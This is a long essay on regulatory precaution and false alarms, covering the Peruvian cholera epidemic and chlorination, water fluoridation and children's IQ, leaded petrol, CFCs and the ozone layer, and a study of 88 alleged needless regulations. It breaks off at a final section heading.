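Cholera reached Peru in January 1991, about a century after South America's last epidemic. By the end of the year, about 320,000 Peruvians had fallen ill and 2,900 had died. In November, under the headline "Cholera epidemic traced to risk miscalculation", the journalist Christopher Anderson reported in *Nature* that Peruvian officials had left many wells unchlorinated because American research had linked the by-products of chlorine to cancer. Critics of the precautionary principle have repeated the story ever since, often making the stronger claim that Peru stopped chlorinating its water.

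Joel Tickner, who later reviewed false alarms with Hansen, examined the claim with Tami Gouveia-Vigeant in *The 1991 Cholera Epidemic in Peru* (2005). They blamed the epidemic mainly on water and sanitation systems that had been inadequate for years. They did not think worry about by-products had been decisive, and concluded that the epidemic was not a case of precaution gone wrong.

Both sides agree that unchlorinated water helped cholera to spread, but disagree about why it was unchlorinated. In 1992, David Swerdlow and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on the outbreak in Trujillo, a large city on the northern coast. The city did not chlorinate its supply, and the water became more contaminated as it passed through the pipes and then stood in people's homes. Chlorine would have killed many of the germs. But a city may lack chlorine because it is short of money, equipment or trained staff.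 Unlike a fear of cancer, these shortages also explain leaking pipes and untreated sewage. Cholera then spread through much of Latin America, where many other cities had similar problems.

Tickner defends precaution and so had a reason to want the story to be false, while critics of precaution had a reason to want it to be true. Establishing the stronger version would require identifying waterworks that had been using chlorine and showing that officials there stopped because of the cancer research, which people who repeat the story rarely do. The research may still have given some officials another reason, or an excuse, not to spend money on chlorine.

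Any official who did reason this way made a serious mistake. Cholera can kill a healthy adult within a day, while by-products may cause cancer in a small share of people after decades. The EPA had responded to the same research by limiting the by-products, and American cities went on disinfecting their water. The World Health Organization also advises waterworks never to weaken disinfection to reduce by-products.

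### Changing the treatment

Waterworks can reduce by-products and still kill germs. They can filter out more of the plant matter before adding chlorine, so the chlorine has less to react with. They can kill most of the germs with ozone or ultraviolet light instead, although ozone forms by-products of its own. They can also add ammonia, which combines with chlorine to make chloramine, a weaker disinfectant that lasts longer in the pipes.

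Race, the city chemist in Ottawa, had found before 1918 that chloramine reacts less than chlorine with matter in river water. When he added chlorine at 10 parts per million, only 3.9 parts were left after an hour because the rest had reacted. When he added the same amount as chloramine, 9.84 parts were left. Race was looking for a cheap and effective disinfectant and knew nothing about trihalomethanes, but chloramine also produces fewer of them because it reacts less with matter in the water.

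Changing the disinfectant can cause new harm. In November 2000 the water supplier for Washington, D.C., switched from chlorine to chloramine to meet limits on chlorine's by-products. Chlorine had helped to maintain a mineral crust inside the city's lead pipes. After the switch the crust began to dissolve, and lead got into the drinking water. In 2004 the supplier started adding a phosphate that formed a new protective layer, and lead levels fell. But lead can permanently damage a young child's brain, and treating the water could not reverse any such damage already done.

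Chloramine also produces by-products, including one that chemists had known about since the early 1980s but could not identify. In November 2024, Julian Fairey and colleagues reported in *Science* that it was an ion made of chlorine, nitrogen and oxygen, which they named chloronitramide. They found it in all 40 samples they took from ten American water systems that used chloramine, and half the samples contained at least 23 micrograms per litre. More than 100 million Americans drink water treated with chloramine. Fairey and colleagues did not know whether the ion was toxic.

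A country can even give up chlorine altogether if it is willing to pay for a replacement. The Netherlands, where Rook made his discovery, had stopped using it in ordinary treatment by about 2005. Patrick Smeets and colleagues explain in *The Dutch Secret* (2009) that Dutch suppliers start with the cleanest water they can find, treat it in several ways, and maintain their pipes so well that germs have little chance to get in or multiply. Jersey City's lawyers had argued along similar lines for sewers, which would have kept filth out of the water. But the change took the Dutch decades, and a poor city with leaking pipes would risk an epidemic if it simply stopped adding chlorine.

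Jersey City was wrong to fear that chlorinated water would poison people, but it was right that nobody could yet know the long-term effects. If the judges had held chlorine back until someone could describe those effects, they would have waited at least 64 years, and chemists would have had little reason to look for by-products of chlorination if nobody was chlorinating water. Rich cities could have built filters and sewers in the meantime, and the 25-city study suggests that filters would have given them most of the benefit. Waiting would have mainly harmed places that could not afford filters and sewers, and families who could not make their own water safe.

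Later officials could reduce the harm that the judges were risking, though the judges could not have known this. The harm built up slowly, and waterworks could change the dose or the method without rebuilding the whole supply. These changes do not help people who drank high levels of by-products before 1979, some of whom may still be falling ill if the link with bladder cancer is real.

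## Fluoridation, leaded petrol and CFCs

Most waterworks kept using chlorine and dealt with its by-products. But governments have ended the use of fluoride in drinking water, lead in petrol, and CFCs, gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, in some places or throughout the world. A city can stop adding fluoride to its water in a day. Leaded petrol for cars stayed on sale somewhere in the world for almost a century, and children it had already poisoned did not recover when sales ended. Countries gave up CFCs faster, but the ozone layer over Antarctica may not recover until about 2066.

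### Adding fluoride to water

In the early twentieth century Frederick McKay, a dentist in Colorado, noticed that many of his patients had brown stains on their teeth but surprisingly few cavities. In 1931 chemists traced the stains to natural fluoride in the local water. Trendley Dean, a dentist at the United States Public Health Service, then compared towns with different amounts of fluoride in their water. Where the water contained about 1 milligram per litre, children had much less tooth decay and only faint marks on their enamel. On 25 January 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water supply.

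The Public Health Service planned a long trial of fluoridation in Grand Rapids, with nearby Muskegon, which had little fluoride in its water, as the comparison city. But in 1950 it endorsed fluoridation for the whole country, and Muskegon began adding fluoride the next year. After eleven years, Dean reported that children born in Grand Rapids since the trial began had over 60 per cent less tooth decay. By then the researchers had no comparison city, which made slow side effects harder to detect, and they had not tested the children's intelligence.

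Some dentists were wary of fluoridation from the start. In October 1944 an editorial in the *Journal of the American Dental Association* argued that the possible harm outweighed the possible good, because slightly higher natural levels of fluoride seemed to damage bones. In 1950 voters in Stevens Point, Wisconsin, rejected fluoridation after opponents campaigned against it, calling it rat poison and objecting to a government medicating people without their consent. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, later treated it as part of a communist plot.

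Dental surveys could not settle the objection about consent, and nobody found the alleged plot. The worry about stained teeth was partly right. In 2015 the American government lowered its recommended fluoride level from 0.7–1.2 milligrams per litre to 0.7, because people were also getting fluoride from toothpaste and other sources and more children had marks on their enamel.

Toothpaste has also made fluoridation less useful. ADA News' *Florida second state to ban community water fluoridation* repeats the CDC's estimate that fluoridation reduces tooth decay by 25 per cent. A 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, looked separately at research since 1975, by which time fluoride toothpaste was common. In those studies, fluoridation prevented decay in about a quarter of one baby tooth per child, and the true figure might be zero.

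### Children's IQ

Concern about fluoride's effect on the brain grew out of studies in parts of China, India and other countries where the groundwater naturally contains unusually high levels of it. The National Toxicology Program, a US government body that assesses whether chemicals are poisonous, began reviewing this research in 2016 and published its findings in August 2024. It concluded with "moderate confidence", the second-highest of its four grades, that children exposed to higher levels, such as more than 1.5 milligrams per litre of drinking water, tended to have lower IQs. According to the program's *Fluoride Exposure*, there were too few data to tell whether the recommended American level of 0.7 milligrams per litre has any effect on IQ.

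Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025), in *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores*, pooled 74 studies for the same programme, 45 of them from China and none from the United States. In the 59 studies that compared groups, the children most exposed to fluoride scored about 7 IQ points lower than those least exposed. The gap was about 3 points in the twelve studies least likely to be biased.

The evidence is much weaker at the doses cities use. Taylor and colleagues found no link between fluoride and IQ in the seven studies of water below 1.5 milligrams per litre. The three better studies suggested a loss of almost 5 IQ points for each extra milligram per litre, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 4. Studies also measured fluoride in urine, which reflects food and toothpaste as well as water. Even below 1.5 milligrams per litre in urine, scores were about one point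 lower for each extra milligram, though this was barely distinguishable from chance. A loss of even one point would matter across a whole country.

*Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) found no link between fluoridation and IQ in adolescence or mental ability later in life among more than 10,000 people who were in their last year of high school in Wisconsin in 1957. But these people were born around 1939, before any city added fluoride to its water. In Science News' *Fluoride in U.S. drinking water does not reduce IQ*, Christine Till, a neuropsychologist at York University in Toronto, points out that the study therefore doesn't cover exposure in the womb and infancy, when the brain develops fastest. *Early Childhood Exposures to Fluorides and Cognitive Neurodevelopment* (Do, Sawyer and colleagues, 2024) found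 no sign of lower IQ among Australians who drank fluoridated water in their first years of life, but the study included only a few hundred people, too few to rule out a loss of a point or two.

### A court ruling and two bans

Campaigners petitioned the EPA in 2016 to ban fluoridation, and sued when it refused. In September 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an "unreasonable risk" of reduced IQ in children, and ordered the EPA to begin making rules to address that risk. According to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, an account of the case by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, no court had ever given the agency such an order after it turned down a petition.

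Chen relied on the EPA's usual practice of keeping people's exposure to a tenth or less of the harmful level, to protect unusually sensitive people. He did not find that fluoridated water was certainly harmful. A tenth of 1.5 milligrams per litre is 0.15, and even if fluoride became harmful only at 4, a tenth of that would be 0.4, still below the 0.7 that cities add. This margin is sensible for a pollutant with no benefit, but a city that applied it to fluoride would lose much of the protection for teeth, so whether to apply it also depends on how well toothpaste can replace fluoridated water.

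The Ninth Circuit's *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) set aside Chen's ruling on 21 May 2026, without deciding whether fluoride was harmful. The appeal judges held that he had taken over the case. Both sides had asked him to decide it on the evidence from the first trial, but he had insisted on seeing the National Toxicology Program's finished review and held a second trial. He must now decide the case again using only the first trial's evidence. *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* (Borst, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer as saying that Chen had to "travel back in time to August 2020". In August 2026 the plaintiffs, led by the campaign group Food & Water Watch (2026), asked the Supreme Court for 60 more days to file an appeal.

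The EPA fought the ruling while conducting its own review of fluoride, which it had promised in April 2025. EPA's *Fluoride in Drinking Water* dates the review plan to 22 January 2026 and the detailed protocol to 3 August. By early December the agency had published no conclusion about harm. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* reports that the US health department also said in April 2025 that it would reconvene an expert task force to make a new recommendation on fluoride.

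Utah's governor signed a ban on fluoridation on 27 March 2025. It took effect on 7 May, and Florida's took effect on 1 July. By May 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond, ten other states were considering bans, while legislatures in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota had rejected them. On 1 December, Terrell (2026) reported in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down* that dental and public health groups had weakened or killed bills to restrict fluoridation. The article appeared in *The New American*, the John Birch Society's magazine.

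The evidence of harm is strongest for water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre. Some American groundwater naturally contains more than that, which the bans on adding fluoride do not change, and the EPA's legal limit is still 4 milligrams. In its appeal, the EPA argued that the one plaintiff on whom the right to sue depended lived in such a place, where the water would exceed the level Chen thought harmful even without added fluoride.

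If researchers later show with high confidence that 0.7 milligrams per litre is safe for the brain, the Utah and Florida bans will be regulatory false positives. Utah's mistake would be harder to correct than necessary because its law also forbids local governments to permit fluoridation, according to ADA News' *Utah becomes first state to ban community water fluoridation*. No town there can resume fluoridation, or serve as a comparison for its neighbours, until the state changes the law.

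### Calgary stops and starts again

Calgary, in western Canada, began adding fluoride to its drinking water in 1991. By 2011 the equipment needed replacing at a cost of about C$6 million, and in February the city council voted to stop. The waterworks did so that May.

Lindsay McLaren and colleagues compared Calgary with Edmonton, a similar city in the same province that had fluoridated its water since 1967. In the 2018–19 school year, they examined about 2,600 seven-year-olds in each city. They found decay in the baby teeth of 65 per cent of the children in Calgary, compared with 55 per cent in Edmonton. They found no clear difference in permanent teeth, but most of those had only recently come through. The two cities may differ in other ways that affect teeth, though the researchers adjusted for several of them.

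In October 2021, 62 per cent of Calgary's voters supported bringing fluoride back. Stopping fluoridation had taken the city about three months. To restart, it had to build new equipment for about C$28 million, and it did not resume until 30 June 2025, almost four years after the vote.

Fluoride added in 2025 could not restore enamel that children had already lost, but dentists could fill the cavities, and baby teeth fall out anyway. So the city could largely repair the harm from stopping fluoridation, although this would involve some pain and dental bills. If fluoride does lower IQ, stopping it would protect future children, but nobody knows how to restore the points that earlier ones had lost. Lead has already lowered children's IQ on a very large scale.

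### The warnings about leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, the rattle of fuel igniting at the wrong moment. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. The European Environment Agency's chapter on the subject, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, takes its title from a description by the ancient Greek physician Dioscorides. In 1922 William Clark, a chemist at the Public Health Service, warned that lead dust from exhausts would settle along busy roads. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

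In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died and about 35 others fell seriously ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The manufacturer suspended sales, and on 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, held a conference on whether leaded petrol was safe.

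The deaths showed that the concentrated liquid was dangerous to the people who made it, but not whether the much weaker exhaust would harm the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that almost every car would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Collingridge described the same dilemma 55 years later. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, thought a factory might control its lead dust but nobody could control it on the roads of a whole country.

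Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. He called the additive an apparent "gift of God" that would save petroleum, and argued that the companies should not abandon it over a danger that nobody had proved. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to report. Its investigators examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men in Ohio. They found more signs of lead in those who worked with leaded petrol but no clear cases of lead poisoning from it. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed that year.

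The committee also warned in its report that wide use might create conditions very different from the ones it had studied. It asked the government to continue the research, but the government did not. For the next four decades Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, did much of the research on lead and health with money from the industry. Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body, partly because he had found it in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but those villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes.

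Midgley had shown that alcohol also prevented knock, but it took at least one part of alcohol to ten of petrol, compared with roughly one part of the lead additive to 1,300. The additive was cheap, and General Motors could patent its use in fuel, which it could not do with ordinary alcohol. By 1936 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

Henderson and Hamilton lost partly because the committee asked whether anyone was ill yet. A poison that builds up over decades will usually pass a seven-month test, as asbestos would have. The government then let sales resume nationwide without monitoring for the harm its own experts had described.

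### How leaded petrol ended

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans had about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as their distant ancestors. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of schoolchildren near Boston. The children with high levels had never seemed ill, but they scored about 4.5 IQ points lower than those with low levels.

American refiners began to remove lead from petrol largely because it ruins catalytic converters by coating the metals inside them. Carmakers planned to use converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required much cleaner exhaust. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted petrol without lead. From July 1974 larger filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars, and sales of leaded petrol shrank as owners replaced their old cars. The EPA also limited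 the lead in each gallon, and in 1985 it ordered a cut of about 90 per cent. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it, though many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Americans' blood lead levels fell almost as soon as refiners cut the lead in petrol. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average fell 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while refiners' use of lead fell by about half. Among children under six, the average was about 15 in the late 1970s and is now below 1. Few public health measures have had such a clear effect, although the United States also removed lead from house paint and food cans in these decades.

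The brain does not recover in the same way. In a trial that Walter Rogan and colleagues reported in 2001, 780 toddlers with high blood lead received either a placebo or succimer, a drug that helps the body get rid of lead. Succimer lowered the children's blood lead, but three years later they did no better than the placebo group on tests of intelligence and behaviour. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 each on average, because of exposure to lead from petrol. They assumed that average results from studies of children held for the whole population, so the total is approximate.

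Lead also stays in soil and dust. In 2021 Eléonore Resongles and colleagues found that up to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne particles still came from petrol, more than 20 years after Britain banned leaded petrol for general sale. Wind and traffic lift the old dust back into the air. A city could dig up its most contaminated soil, but not all the soil that contains lead. Adults who grew up near busy roads in the 1970s also carry some of the lead in their bones, which release it slowly for decades.

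### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to invent CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people if they leaked. In 1930 he inhaled some of the new gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs replaced a known danger, and people had little reason to fear them. By the 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronic parts.

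The warning came in June 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis in *Nature*. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which react with ozone, a form of oxygen that shields the Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

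Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs after people had used them for over forty years, so this was not strictly an early fear. But they gave the warning before anyone had observed ozone loss, based on chemistry that other scientists could check. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1977 the government announced a ban on most CFC aerosols, which took effect over the next two years. Refrigerators and air conditioners were exempt because their makers had no ready replacement for CFCs.

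In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984, with better data on the reactions, it expected only 2 to 4 per cent. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Chemists later worked out that ice clouds in the very cold polar air speed up the release of chlorine. A policymaker who had relaxed as the estimates fell would have been badly wrong despite following the best science available.

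In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998 and to review the limits as the science changed, and they later tightened those limits repeatedly. Rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

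The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs last so long. CFC-12, once the standard gas in refrigerators, stays in the air for about 100 years on average. Of every tonne that leaked in 2000, about 610 kilograms will still be in the air in 2050. Nobody has a practical way to remove it. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to the Montreal Protocol. Until then, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, and some people will develop skin cancers or cataracts that they would otherwise have avoided.

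The damage would have been far greater without the treaty. The EPA estimated in 2020 that the protocol and its later amendments would prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Those figures depend on a model of what would have happened if CFC use had kept growing.

### What made withdrawal possible

A ban is easier to enforce when only a few companies make the product. DuPont, an American firm, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and announced in March 1988 that it would stop. But a small number of producers can also defend a product well. Ethyl controlled American sales of the lead additive in 1925 and had the money to shape research on it for forty years. Innospec, the last large maker, admitted in a British court in 2010 that it had bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying the additive. The companies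 changed their behaviour when their interests changed. General Motors turned against lead when it needed catalytic converters, and DuPont expected to sell the chemicals that would replace CFCs.

Those chemicals still had to be developed. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty became likely. CFCs were much easier to replace in spray cans, because propane and butane worked well and cost less. Governments could therefore ban CFCs first where they were easy to replace, and use the threat of a wider ban to push companies to research substitutes for the rest. In 1984, industry would have told an official that refrigerators could not do without CFCs, and this would have been true only because nobody was seriously trying to replace them.

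Substitutes can also cause harm, as chloramine did in Washington. American refiners replaced lead partly with MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce them too.

Governments also found it easier to act, and to keep acting, when they could measure the harm. Blood tests showed within months whether reducing lead in petrol lowered the amount in people's bodies. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although official production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Nobody has a comparable test for fluoride, because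 an effect of one IQ point would be too small to separate from the other influences on a child's score. Utah and Florida ended fluoridation anyway, since it is easy enough to stop that a government can do so on weak evidence, whether or not the decision is right.

In all three cases, officials could act at a few central points without persuading millions of users. A waterworks adds fluoride at its treatment plants, and refiners added lead before the petrol reached filling stations. The Montreal Protocol extended this control across borders by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so manufacturers gained little by moving there. Central control did not affect products people already owned. Old cars went on burning leaded petrol for years, and CFCs still leak from discarded refrigerators and foam in the walls of buildings.

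| | Fluoridation | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1944, about bones; concern about IQ came decades later | 1922, and publicly in 1925 | 1974 |
| Wide use | From the 1950s | From the late 1920s | From the 1930s in refrigerators; later in spray cans |
| Withdrawal | Calgary from 2011 to 2025; Utah and Florida from 2025 | Last road sales in the United States by 1996, worldwide in 2021 | Aerosols in the United States from the late 1970s; nearly all production by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere |
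| Time to repair | Exposure from water ends within days | Years for blood lead; decades or longer for bones and soil | Until about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica |
| Lasting damage | Marks on enamel; loss of IQ unproven at 0.7 milligrams per litre | Lower IQ in people exposed as children | Extra skin cancers and cataracts |

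## How often early fears have proved wrong

Scientists were right to warn about leaded petrol and CFCs, and people in Jersey City were wrong to fear that chlorinated water would poison them. But a few famous cases don't show how often early fears are mistaken. The most thorough attempt at a count began with a gap in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, which covered only hazards that proved real. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for such examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the agency's second report in 2013.

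### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The researchers searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. One was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), which Hansen and Tickner cite for 28 of the 88.

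For each case, they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, and journal articles if there was nothing better. They then applied their strict definition of a regulatory false positive, which set a threshold of 67 per cent confidence. Bans and compulsory labels counted as official action, but decisions to do more research did not.

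| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No authority had acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk had to be weighed against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu |

Some cases, such as nitrites in bacon, fitted neither side's story. Nitrites protect against botulism, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks that reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these chemicals. Critics called the episode a health scare, but Hansen and Tickner thought it looked like sensible management.

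### The four confirmed mistakes

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and experts believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March, President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu specialists, who voted unanimously to vaccinate everyone, and he asked Congress for $135 million.

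About 40 million of the 200 million Americans were vaccinated against swine flu. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, and six patients had died. One in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people was developing the syndrome, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people, so the government suspended the programme. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. In 1979 Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues counted 532 cases of the syndrome among vaccinated people, of whom 32 died, though a few of the 532 would have developed it without the vaccine. Federal and local governments had spent more than $124 million on the programme, and the 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost about another $100 million.

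Ford had some reason to act. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a one-in-fifty chance of another like it meant 1,400 expected deaths. But he had a better choice than injecting everyone at once. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus came back. This would have been an option in Sunstein's sense, because doctors can still use a stored vaccine but cannot take back an injection. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distribution would then take too long. This objection was serious, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the flu became widespread. But according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. The government also kept to its plan after researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers and only four developed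 even minor symptoms.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label on products containing it. Scientists later concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats probably does not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill germs and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for tinned bacon in 1963 but withdrew the approval in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It gave no new approvals until the 1980s. The World Health Organization found in 1981 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. Hansen and Tickner argue that the delay did little harm because food companies could have prevented the same infections with better hygiene. But many companies did not do so, and the people who caught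 food poisoning in those years never learned that irradiation might have prevented it.

The remaining mistake concerned southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that ruined much of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting in 1971. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

These cases are weak evidence about early fears of new technologies. Swine flu and corn blight are natural diseases, and in 1976 officials introduced the precaution itself too quickly. People had been eating saccharin for decades before the rat studies. Of the four, only irradiation was a fairly new technology that authorities held back because of a danger that proved not to exist.

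### What four out of 88 means

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of false positives should not prevent warranted precaution. Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but that figure does not measure how often early fears prove wrong or how often regulators make mistakes.

The 88 cases are accusations, mostly by people who thought governments regulated too much, so the researchers measured how often these critics could prove their point to a strict standard. Some critics had listed real hazards, including global warming, radon gas and the hole in the ozone layer. Measuring how often regulators are wrong would require starting with all the precautions that governments have taken, which nobody has done. The fact that determined critics could name so few clear errors is some evidence that such errors are uncommon,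 but they could name only the errors that had come to light. When a government bans a product early, people stop using it and scientists have less reason to study it, so a mistaken ban can go unnoticed for decades. Researchers kept studying saccharin partly because Congress had stopped the FDA from banning it and millions of people were still eating it.

Hansen and Tickner do not count a fear as an error if no authority acted on it, however much harm it did. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet*, after studying 12 children, that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be connected with autism. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. British officials recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner class the affair as an unregulated alarm. Yet the share of two-year-olds in England who had received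 the vaccine fell from 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04, and by 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in Britain.

The table also allows very different estimates of how often fears prove false, depending on how one counts the undecided cases. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner called real or false, four were false, or one in eight. If the 11 unregulated alarms were all false, the share would be 15 of 43, about a third. If the 32 undecided fears were all false too, it would be 47 of 75, or 63 per cent. That last figure is certainly too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women before its maker stopped selling it.

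Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected to the "real" cases. He praised the idea of testing the precautionary principle against its record, but complained that Hansen and colleagues had called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a proven cause. He argued that researchers using such criteria could find no false positives even if there were many.

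Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 version, Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that deciding whether a risk is real is partly a policy judgement. They said they had set out their criteria so that others could repeat the exercise, and that the large number of cases made them confident in the main result.

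Cox's criticism holds for some of the entries. The 28 risks classed as real include the claim that homocysteine, a substance in the blood, clogs the arteries. People with high levels do have more heart disease, but in large trials reported from 2006 onwards, patients who took vitamins to lower their homocysteine had about as many heart attacks as those who did not. Reclassifying this case would not add a regulatory false positive, however, because no authority had restricted anything in response to it. Cox's criticism therefore does more to weaken the claim that a third of the fears were justified than the claim that confirmed regulatory errors are few.

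### A different sample

The sociologist Allan Mazur used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to judge the warnings in 31 public controversies about technology from between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected the cases in the 1970s. Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to a review in *Resources* of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

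About 42 per cent of these warnings were false, nearly ten times the rate that the other study might seem to show. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample, they are so few that the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three-fifths. They also leave out warnings that never became public controversies, such as Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos.

Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from a government agent or a campaign group. Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of health threats. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's case against the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) is an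 exception, because she was writing as a journalist and her readers had already been through several other scares.

New research findings can be unreliable. *A precautionary public health protection strategy* (2010), an article about power lines and childhood leukaemia, repeats a comparison between early studies of disease and medical screening tests, which produce many false positives. Suppose scientists study 1,000 chemicals, of which 10 are harmful. Their studies detect eight of the harmful ones but also wrongly implicate 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 50. Newspapers could then report 58 alarms, of which only eight, or 14 per cent, would be true. If other scientists studied those 58 chemicals again with the same accuracy, they would implicate about nine, of which six or seven would really be harmful.

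One repetition would therefore turn a list of mostly false alarms into a list of mostly true ones. This may explain much of the disagreement about early fears. People who remember last month's headlines think of the 58, while people who study regulation usually see the nine, because officials seldom act on a single result. However, in *Shifting Sands*, a series for the National Association of Scholars, an American advocacy group, Randall, Young and Kindzierski (2025) argue that findings other scientists cannot reproduce still affect government rules.

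### The undecided cases now

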